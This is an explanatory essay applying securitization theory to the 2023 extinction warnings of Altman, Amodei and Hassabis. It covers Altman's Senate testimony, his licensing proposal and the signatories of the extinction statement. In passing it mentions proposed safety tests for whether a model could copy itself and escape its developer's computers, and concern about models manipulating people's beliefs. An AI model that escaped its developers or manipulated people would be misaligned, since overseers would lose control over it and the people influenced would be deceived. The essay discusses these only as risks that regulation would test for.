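# Warnings of human extinction by the leaders of frontier AI companies

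## What makes a warning a securitizing speech act?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading artificial intelligence companies, warned legislators and the public that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. They asked governments for rules while continuing to build the technology. In May of that year all three signed the extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Some listeners thought the leaders were speaking candidly about a danger they were best placed to understand, while others thought they were promoting their products or trying to get regulators to shut out competitors. People still disagreed about this at the end of 2026.

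The three companies had different owners but overlapping backers. OpenAI, which Sam Altman ran from San Francisco, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns and that the nonprofit's board controlled. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and announced another investment, reportedly of $10 billion, in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its biggest early investor was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. By early 2023 Google had bought about 10 percent of Anthropic. Google already owned DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis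 had co-founded in London in 2010 and sold to it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind.

Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, covers public claims like the ones these executives made. It concerns what a speaker does by declaring that something threatens survival, and what other people have to do before the declaration has any effect. It does not cover whether the threat is real.

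### Doing things by saying them

Securitization theory borrows its central idea from the philosophy of language. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that look like statements but report nothing. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" is making a promise, not describing one. Placing a bet, naming a ship and giving a warning work the same way. It makes little sense to ask whether such an utterance is true, but it can succeed or fail, and Austin listed the conditions for success. There has to be an accepted procedure, and the right people have to invoke it in the right circumstances and carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure presupposes certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and behave accordingly afterwards.

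EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, a reference guide to the book, explains that the effect of a failed condition depends on which condition fails. If the wrong person performs the procedure, or the procedure is done incorrectly, the act misfires and is void. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a hull and shouts a name has not named the ship. An insincere act succeeds but is defective, which Austin called an abuse. A man who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so has still made a promise, so his creditor has grounds to complain.

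An insincere warning is still a warning, and it may still influence the people who hear it. The sincerity condition covers both what speakers believe when they give the warning and how they act afterward, and outsiders can usually observe only how they act.

Austin also distinguished illocutionary acts from perlocutionary acts. A speaker performs an illocutionary act, such as warning someone, in saying the words. A speaker brings about a perlocutionary act, such as frightening or convincing someone, by saying the words, and only if the hearer responds.

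### The Copenhagen School

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Wæver applied the idea of a speech act to national security. He argued that when an official calls something a security problem, "the utterance itself is the act". By using the word "security", a representative of the state claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block some development. Most of his field instead treated threats as facts that analysts could measure well or badly.

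Wæver's clearest case was communist Eastern Europe. The regimes there saw almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing, and calling it a security matter gave them a pretext for acting against anyone who went too far. Western politicians who pursued détente tried to remove that pretext by making the regimes feel safer. The speech act could also fail. In Wæver's account, the regimes collapsed from the centre in 1989 because nobody in the ruling elites wanted to issue the call to order any more.

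Three years after that essay, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a general framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the main text of what other scholars call the Copenhagen School. They put public issues on a scale. Governments leave the issues at one end alone and handle those in the middle through ordinary politics, with debate, budgets and legislation. Securitized issues are at the other end. Somebody has presented them as an existential threat, "justifying actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure" (the book, quoted by de Wilde). De Wilde describes securitization as a stronger form of politicization, in which an issue already on the agenda moves to the top of it.

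Britain's path to the invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a convenient case for seeing how the parts of the theory fit together.

The **securitizing actor** was the prime minister, Tony Blair. A securitizing actor is the person or body that declares something to be in mortal danger and calls for action, and the declaration is the securitizing move. In 1995 Wæver had state elites in mind, but Juha Vuori argued in 2008 that people outside official authority can also make such moves if they have enough social standing, often to push an issue onto the agenda of those who can act. Floyd (2020) quotes this argument in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* and calls such speakers securitization requesters. Company executives can ask for a law but cannot pass one, so they would have to count as speakers of this type.

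The **existential threat** was Iraq's supposed arsenal of chemical, biological and perhaps one day nuclear weapons, and the chance that terrorists would get hold of some of it. For Wæver, a threat is existential only if it would "alter the premises for all other questions", so that it makes no sense to deal with anything else first.

The **referent object** is the thing whose survival is at stake. Blair spoke chiefly of Britain and its national security, but also of Iraq's neighbours and the authority of the United Nations. The **extraordinary measure** was a war begun without a new Security Council resolution expressly authorizing it. Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* that, for the Copenhagen School, the main effect of speaking "security" is that an audience may come to tolerate the breaking of rules that people would otherwise have obeyed.

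Scholars agree less on how far outside the rules a measure has to lie. In another article, Floyd traces the school's idea of the exception to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the executive decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. She objects that few securitizations today fit that description. This matters for any speaker who asks for a new agency or licence, because legislatures create both by ordinary means.

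The **audience** is whoever has to accept the securitizing move, in this case at least the British public and the House of Commons. The move is an attempt at securitization, which happens only once the audience accepts it.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also named three facilitating conditions, which Stritzel sets out. The first is that the claim follows the "grammar of security", the language of survival, priority and urgency, as Blair's case did. The government's dossier of September 2002 included the claim that Iraqi forces could deploy some of their weapons within 45 minutes of an order, and Blair told Parliament that delay would only make the eventual conflict worse. The second condition is the speaker's standing with the audience. A prime minister who has read the intelligence reports has considerable standing, because hardly anyone else can check what he says. The third is the nature of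 the alleged threat, since some things are easier to present as dangerous than others. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, so Blair did not have to explain why Iraqi chemical weapons might be frightening.

A warning can meet these conditions without being true. American and British inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion of Iraq, but the securitizing move had already succeeded. The speaker does not have to be sincere either, although Austin, whose work suggested such conditions, included sincerity among his. A student of securitization can therefore describe in full how a warning worked without deciding whether the speaker believed it.

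Securitization theory is well suited to explaining how warnings work but, taken alone, is of little use for deciding whom to believe. This limitation is partly deliberate. Wæver thought it unavoidable that those who run a political order can use the security label for "specific, self-serving purposes". He also rejected the usual reply that critics could define an authentic kind of security by consulting the people's real interests. In his view, all attempts to define such interests had failed.

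### Who has to be convinced?

The 1998 book's definition makes securitization depend on the audience: "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such." Yet the book says little about the audience. Floyd finds that it appears only once, in a decisive role, and is missing from the chapters on the military, environmental, economic and other sectors.

Thierry Balzacq made the best-known objection to the Copenhagen School's theory in a 2005 article. If "security" is an illocutionary act, the official performs it by speaking, whether or not anyone else agrees. If an audience has to agree, the act is persuasion, which is perlocutionary, and scholars have to study who the listeners are, what they already fear, and what power they hold over the outcome. The Copenhagen School wanted both, and Stritzel points to a single page where it describes securitization as a process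 of building a shared understanding and also as something done by the utterance alone. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, a later article on securitizing language, describes the same tension as a choice between one event, in which the word and the emergency occur together, and a social process with two stages.

The objection seems right. Stritzel notes that the theory leaves open which audience matters most when there are several, when an audience counts as persuaded, and whether it makes sense to talk of acceptance when the speaker is a dictator. Two scholars can therefore apply the theory correctly to the same warning and disagree about whether it succeeded, because one looks at a frightened public and the other at a legislature that has done nothing.

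*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe 2008) offers the most useful correction, building on Balzacq and using the Iraq case to distinguish two kinds of audience support. Moral support is agreement that the threat is real and a matter of security, and the general public can give it. Formal support is a decision to adopt the extraordinary measures, made by those with the authority to do so, which in Britain meant Parliament. Roe therefore divides securitization into two stages: identification, when people come to see something as a threat, and mobilization, when they act on it. He considers formal support more crucial than moral support.

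On 15 February 2003, one of the largest demonstrations in British history filled central London to oppose the Iraq war. The Commons still approved military action on 18 March, by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion began two days later. Conversely, the public can share a fear without lawmakers approving any action in response. Sharing the fear doesn't always mean supporting the action either, since a voter could easily have thought Saddam Hussein dangerous and still opposed an invasion.

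Wertman and Kaunert (2023) make a related distinction between formal audiences, whose role comes from the rules of the state, and political audiences, whose role comes from how the political actors perceive the situation. The 2003 Commons vote on the Iraq war shows why the second category might be useful. Blair could have gone to war without a vote under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name, but he held one because he judged it politically necessary. On these definitions the Commons was arguably a political audience, even though it gave formal support in Roe's sense.

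Floyd doubts that securitization requires the audience's consent. She argues that securitization scholars have built their own hopes for democratic deliberation into the concept, and she would use the word "audience" only for the people a speaker actually addresses. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, many people in the affected areas at first denied the disease, and some attacked the workers who came to bury the dead safely. The emergency measures continued anyway. This is a fair counterexample when the speaker already has the power to act. But a speaker who has to ask a government for the measures cannot get them without that audience's consent.

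### When the thing to be saved is humanity

In 1995 Wæver argued that security refers to the state, and that extending the concept to individuals or the whole world would make it meaningless. He later partly abandoned this view. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examines "macrosecuritizations", securitizations on a scale above the state, where the referent object might be a civilization, a political order such as the "free world", or humanity as a whole. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), one of a few studies to apply the theory to AI, adds that a macrosecuritization organizes many smaller securitizations around a central danger. During the Cold War, for example, dozens of governments understood their local conflicts as parts of one struggle.

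Buzan and Wæver also explain why such claims are rare. States and similar groups can easily cast one another as threats, and each has an audience at home for doing so. It is hard to find an audience for a claim about a danger to everyone, because humanity has no parliament. People in any country might give moral support, but formal support has to come from national governments, acting alone or by treaty, and their members answer to voters who want their own country safe first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the emphasis on national security often clashes with the demands of global security, because rivalry between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires. Officials may hear a warning about a danger to humanity as a warning about a foreign competitor.

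### A speaker at the source of the danger

In nearly all of this literature, the danger comes from somebody else. Wæver described security as a field of contending wills, in which one party tries to override the sovereignty of another. Buzan had pointed out that environmental threats are generally unintentional, and Wæver thought this helped to explain why scholars argued over the idea of "environmental security". He also noted that because people are used to looking for threats beyond their own borders, labeling a problem a security issue is likely to distract them from their own contribution to it.

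For Floyd, a securitizing speech act is partly a warning to whoever is causing the threat and partly a promise of protection to the referent object. In her scheme, a company that poisons the environment is a "threatener", an agent at the source of the danger. An arms manufacturer that urges governments to act against a threat is a securitization requester. Sometimes it very likely does this just to sell its products, and sometimes because it perceives a real danger.

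Neither place quite suits the executives of 2023. Polluters do not usually warn legislatures about their own pollution, and arms manufacturers warn about the other side's missiles. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis ran companies at the source of the danger they described, and they also asked governments to protect humanity from it. If Floyd is right about whom such speech addresses, they were in part warning themselves. They could have heeded that warning without any audience's consent, though if one company had stopped, the other two could have continued.

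## What did Sam Altman tell the Senate in May 2023?

Altman was the first of the three chief executives to bring his warning to Congress. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, he testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the kind of system OpenAI was selling. Altman told the senators that AI could do great harm and that the government should license the most powerful systems, but he never told them that AI could cause human extinction.

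The hearing lasted almost three hours, and the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that much of it concerned subjects other than extinction. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, opened by playing a recording of words written by ChatGPT, spoken in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. Senators then asked about songwriters' royalties, local newspapers, privacy, children's safety and elections. Several said that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not repeat the mistake. That regret probably helped Altman, who was offering them a chance to act early on AI.

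### What he wrote and what he said

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman wrote mostly about OpenAI's products and the precautions around them. He described a tutoring program at Khan Academy and a pool installer with dyslexia who credited an AI email tool with helping him win a $260,000 contract. He also discussed privacy, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. He did not mention extinction or the possibility that people might lose control of a machine more capable than they are. His most serious language was about future models, which OpenAI was preparing to test for capabilities that "could be significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He wrote that the benefits of the tools already on the market "vastly outweigh the risks", and he repeated the phrase aloud.

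Near the end of his written testimony, Altman made three suggestions about regulation. First, he wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives for companies to comply in full. Second, he wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to help write the safety standards and keep them up to date. Third, he wanted policymakers to look at how licensing could work on a global scale.

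Speaking to the senators, Altman put the proposal more tentatively, saying the government "might consider" licensing and offering it only as an example. But he also replaced registration with testing. That made the spoken version, if anything, stricter, because a company that needs a licence has to wait for permission rather than just tell the government what it is doing.

A new federal agency for AI, the idea that dominated the rest of the morning, was in neither version and came up in questioning. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, asked Marcus which existing agency could handle AI, and Marcus said the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then asked Altman whether the government should license tools like his, and whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them. Altman replied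 that OpenAI had been calling for licences and would be enthusiastic about an agency. On the public record, he was accepting an idea that other people had raised, but that record may be incomplete, since he had met at least two of the senators privately.

### The question about his worst fear

Blumenthal had said in his opening remarks that the loss of huge numbers of jobs was perhaps his biggest nightmare about AI. When he questioned Altman, he quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and asked what Altman's own biggest nightmare was.

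The sentence comes from a blog post Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, and it was about human extinction, not jobs. He explained in the post that a superhuman machine could wipe people out without malice, simply by pursuing some other goal with no regard for them. In a second post soon afterwards, he called on governments to regulate the development of such machines.

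Altman could have corrected Blumenthal at the hearing, but he talked about jobs instead. He said the impact on jobs would be significant and hard to predict. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", said it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, and was optimistic about the jobs of the future. Montgomery also talked about jobs. Marcus, who answered last, pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Marcus did not think it was employment, and he thought it "germane to find out".

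Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman returned briefly to employment, then said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many different ways and was why he and his colleagues had started the company. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added, and he said he wanted to work with the government to prevent that.

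Altman's answer was very vague, because "significant harm to the world" could mean anything from a corrupted election or a deep recession to the death of everyone alive. He did not say which he had in mind, and he did not repeat or retract his sentence from 2015. Blumenthal then moved on to Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and nobody asked Altman again what going "quite wrong" would involve.

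Altman came closest to discussing human extinction later in the morning, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what reforms they would want under three assumptions. These were that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway and do damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us". Altman's answer included safety standards aimed at the third danger, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He offered no opinion on how likely it was that AI would kill everyone.

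Near the end, Altman said the hearing had dealt mostly with current risks. He thought this was appropriate, but he also wanted time for the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal, who said he had talked to Altman privately, agreed and added that the danger might be closer than a lot of people appreciated. Altman may well have told him more in private. At the hearing itself, the talk of humanity's end came from Blumenthal, who was quoting an old blog post, and from Kennedy, who was posing a hypothetical. Altman was blunter elsewhere in 2023, but anyone who cites this hearing as the day he warned Congress of extinction is attributing the senators' words to him.

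Altman's reticence is also some evidence against the theory that he went to Washington to frighten people with stories of doom. The chair of the hearing quoted Altman's own warning of doom to him, and Altman declined to repeat it.

### The licensing proposal in detail

Kennedy had asked for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman proposed three. First, a new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Second, a model would have to meet safety standards, which would include passing specific tests, before anyone could deploy it. Third, auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check whether the model met the standards.

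Altman had no settled answer on where the threshold should lie. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him to define what the law should cover. Altman said the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, but legislators would have to keep changing the threshold as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write down. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant, Altman wanted to reply later in writing. Ossoff persisted, and Altman named two: the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

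The first of these, persuasion, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. Earlier that morning Altman had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. If persuasion is the test, GPT-4 might already have needed a licence. Yet when Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, Altman told her that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, not for what models could do at the time. AGI is, loosely, a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and he was not sure how long it would take to get there. Under the scheme he described to Hirono, OpenAI could have kept selling its existing products without a licence. Altman told Ossoff that he was improvising, but a legislator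 drafting the bill would have had to choose between the two answers.

Altman said that startups, individual researchers and the open-source community, whose models outsiders can download and modify, should have a different and lighter framework as long as their models stayed below the capability threshold. They would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model could also cause great harm. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and he warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". An open-source model above the threshold would presumably still have needed a licence. Critics later argued that the leading companies stood to gain from such a system despite the exemption.

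Durbin worried that an American agency would have no power over developers abroad. Altman agreed that the rules needed global reach and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that others would have to follow because of its influence over the supply of advanced chips. But he told Graham that this need not mean a world organization. When Welch said that building an AI system should require a licence, as building a nuclear reactor does, Altman called it "a great analogy".

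Altman did not support a pause in training. In March, an open letter had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley asked the witnesses whether they agreed with it. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he saw no reason not to train a new model. He preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length, though he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and have to stop. Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, also opposed the pause. Blumenthal said that America's adversaries would not wait, and Booker said that nobody was going to pause.

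Altman sounded even more cautious in writing. After the hearing, Kennedy asked him which factors mattered most in drafting a law. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied on 22 June that a wide range of existing laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products, and that he looked forward to helping develop "a balanced approach".

### Where IBM and Marcus disagreed with him

IBM, the other company at the hearing, instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Montgomery called this "precision regulation". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, assess the system's effects and attest that they had done so. A bank that used AI to decide on loans, for example, would face such rules whatever model it used.

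Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency, and she said she didn't think so. He then asked whether companies should need a licence, and she said potentially, for some tools. Graham replied that he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Montgomery later softened her position, answering "absolutely" when Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

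Hirono made the better objection to IBM's approach. The same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so a law that regulates AI by its use is hard to apply to a system with nearly every use. The objection is stronger for the dangers Altman wanted to test for. If a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, nobody is using it for a purpose that a regulator could have listed beforehand. But Montgomery was right that existing regulators could act on present harms immediately, whereas Congress would first have to create the agency Altman proposed.

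Like Altman, Marcus supported a licence and an agency, but they differed over what should trigger the rules. Marcus wanted a safety review, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, before any company released a system to something like 100 million people. The developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms, and the agency could recall a product after its release. ChatGPT already had about that many users, so Marcus's rule would have covered the sort of product that Altman told Hirono he did not want to license. Marcus also wanted independent scientists to examine the systems and the data behind them. He complained that outsiders could not judge GPT-4's biases because OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained the model on.

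Marcus also had different worries from Altman. He talked about persuasive lies, bad medical advice and chatbots that encourage suicide, and suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. He had signed the letter calling for a pause, but he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back mass deployment than research.

### Pay and equity

After Altman listed his three requests, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman said. Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version published the same day, records him starting to say "I make no…" before breaking off. Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved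 it.

No other senator asked about his personal stake. Altman stood to gain or lose depending on whether his audience believed him, but in two sentences he seemed to have resolved most of that concern.

Altman's answer about his equity and pay was incomplete. By late 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that he held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a fund at Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before he began working there full time. In December 2024, Altman told an interviewer at the *New York Times*'s DealBook conference that he still had a sliver of equity through that fund and had once had some through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm. He called the amount insignificant to him, which is plausible because he was already rich from other investments. His description of his pay was roughly right,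 since OpenAI reported it as about $76,000 in its tax filing for 2023.

He had other financial ties to OpenAI's business that Kennedy did not ask about. Until the spring of 2024 he was the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, although OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it. He had put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to use nuclear fusion to generate electricity, which AI data centres might one day buy. He also owned a large stake in Reddit, which agreed in May 2024 to give OpenAI access to its users' posts.

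Altman's claim to have "no equity" was therefore true of shares in his own name, but false if indirect holdings count. The sums in the Y Combinator fund seem too small to have shaped what he said about AI. Still, he was under oath, the question was about money, and he could easily have mentioned the fund. His investments in other companies seem a more plausible source of bias, as does his position running one of the most important companies in the world, which he could value without owning any of it. In his written testimony, he said that OpenAI's independent directors hold no equity but did not mention whether he held any.

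### How the senators judged him

Durbin called the hearing historic. He could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He was referring to IBM as well as OpenAI, and he asked Montgomery to explain the change of heart.

Altman's request for regulation was less novel than he made it sound. MediaWell, a site run by the Social Science Research Council, pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also called for more regulation of his industry in his first appearance before Congress, in 2018. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, noted at the hearing that companies had been asking Congress for a data privacy law, which it had failed to pass. An Associated Press report on the hearing in Fortune (2023) said that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned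 against heavy-handed rules. Two years later, according to Tech Policy Press, Altman and other executives urged another Senate committee to take a hands-off approach.

MediaWell found the senators more conciliatory towards Altman than they had been towards Zuckerberg in 2018. Graham told Altman he was on the right track. Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" for running a company under a nonprofit that capped its investors' profits, and said their conversations had led him to believe in Altman's values. Blumenthal complained about industries that favour rules in general but oppose every specific one, then said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

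Even Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, vouched for Altman's sincerity. He had opened by saying that the big technology companies' plan came down to "Trust us", and had asked why anyone should, given the money at stake. He said OpenAI had promised to work free of the need for financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. Near the end, though, he told the senators that from the next chair Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television did not convey. This is weak evidence, because people are poor at judging sincerity by watching someone speak. But Marcus had no obvious reason to flatter Altman, and his doubts were more about the company's incentives than about Altman's honesty. He told Booker that other people could buy a company like OpenAI and do what they liked with it.

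Several speakers worried that AI or its regulation would strengthen the largest companies, though none of them accused Altman of wanting this. Booker found it "terrifying" how few companies controlled so much of people's lives, and asked whether AI would concentrate power further. Altman conceded that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and said this had dangers but would also give regulators fewer companies to watch. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. He said the rules might look like action but in practice just keep out the little players. Blumenthal also warned of rules that help "the big guys to get bigger", and said the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific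 expertise.

Hawley doubted that a new agency would work, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He proposed a new federal law that would let people sue AI companies for harm. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue, then said that clearer laws on the subject would definitely be a good thing. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), published that day by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, focused on election integrity and company liability.

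## Which company executives signed the extinction statement?

Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after the Senate hearing, where he had avoided the word "extinction". Hassabis and Amodei also signed it, as did the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Inflection AI and Stability AI. The chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and IBM did not.

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

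### Why the text was so short

David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said that human extinction from AI had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a text that such people could sign without agreeing on anything else. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message. He told O'Brien of the Associated Press that the scientists he hoped to bring together might disagree about both the most likely dangers and the remedies.

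In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organizers wrote that they also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it and knows that the others do too. A researcher may keep her worries to herself because she thinks few others share them, and a public list of names can correct that. For this purpose, having many signatures mattered more than having a detailed text.

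They first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month. It then reached several large AI companies, where employees began to sign. Roose counted more than 350 names on the day of release. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, but Altman had published his in 2015.

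### The names, company by company

The table uses the Center's full list as of October 2024, which includes people who signed after the release. Names in brackets are chief executives who did not sign.

| Company | Did the chief executive sign? | Others who signed, and their posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, Sam Altman | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, co-founders; about two dozen other staff |
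| Anthropic | Yes, Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei, president; Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-founders; several other staff |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, Demis Hassabis | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer; more than 50 other staff |
| Rest of Google | No (Sundar Pichai) | James Manyika, senior vice president; Marian Croak, Yossi Matias and Jay Yagnik, vice presidents; other staff |
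| Microsoft | No (Satya Nadella) | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer; a few other staff |
| Meta | No (Mark Zuckerberg) | Felix Juefei Xu, research scientist; Angie French, director of marketing science |
| Amazon | No (Andy Jassy) | Nobody |
| Apple | No (Tim Cook) | Nobody |
| Nvidia | No (Jensen Huang) | Nobody |
| IBM | No (Arvind Krishna) | Elliot Nelson, research scientist; Cheranellore Vasudevan, senior technical staff member |
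| xAI | No (Elon Musk) | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, co-founders |
| Inflection AI | Yes, Mustafa Suleyman | Nobody |
| Stability AI | Yes, Emad Mostaque | Stanislav Fort, head of language models |
| Cohere | No (Aidan Gomez) | Nobody |
| Hugging Face | No (Clément Delangue) | Nobody |

The table includes two co-founders of xAI, which Musk announced only in July 2023, after the statement's release. They either signed late or signed under other titles that the Center later changed. Bill Gates also signed, but from his private office, Gates Ventures, and he had left Microsoft's board in 2020.

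### Absence and refusal

We can infer little from a missing name alone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not on the list, yet a week before the release he published a post with Altman and Sutskever calling for international oversight of superintelligence. Pichai, who is also absent, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. Neither man seems to have been hostile to the idea, and either may not have got round to signing. The statement also spread through personal contacts, so some absent executives may never have been asked to sign.

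Other executives who did not sign sounded unconcerned. Nadella told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, two weeks after his chief technology officer and chief scientific officer had signed. Huang told a *New Yorker* writer that November that he had never worried about the technology. When an interviewer on *Good Morning America* raised extinction, Cook called for regulation but did not address the question. These remarks may explain why the three men did not sign, but none of them said so.

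Meta's leaders did not sign, as the organizers pointed out in their press release. Time reported that no Meta employees were on the list, though some staff soon signed. The company gave no reason for its leaders' absence. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom signed. LeCun told the BBC that the usual reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming", according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from a British Christian charity.

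He gave his reasons in June, calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He thought that sufficiently intelligent machines were far off, that people would be able to switch them off, and that people could choose not to build a machine that looked unsafe. The last reason is the weakest because it assumes that developers would recognize the danger in time and that all of them would then hold back. At the time, three companies whose leaders had just signed a warning were racing one another to build more powerful systems.

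Meta had a business reason to dislike the warning. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted on the day the statement was released that Meta had an open-source policy. It shared models such as Llama with outsiders, and rules written to prevent extinction could have restricted that. LeCun connected the two issues himself in a post on 31 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, which said that at least one big technology company was "open sourcing AI models and not lying about AI existential risk". The company had been sensitive about the subject since long before Llama. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, with LeCun among the guests, to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

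LeCun kept his opinion after he left Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he told Axios "Don't listen to CEOs", arguing that they had a vested interest in talking up the power of their products. This time he was mainly criticizing warnings about jobs, but he also complained that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. He still had a commercial interest, since by then he had his own company betting on a different approach to AI, but his view is hard to attribute to Meta's business alone.

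### The letter they had not signed

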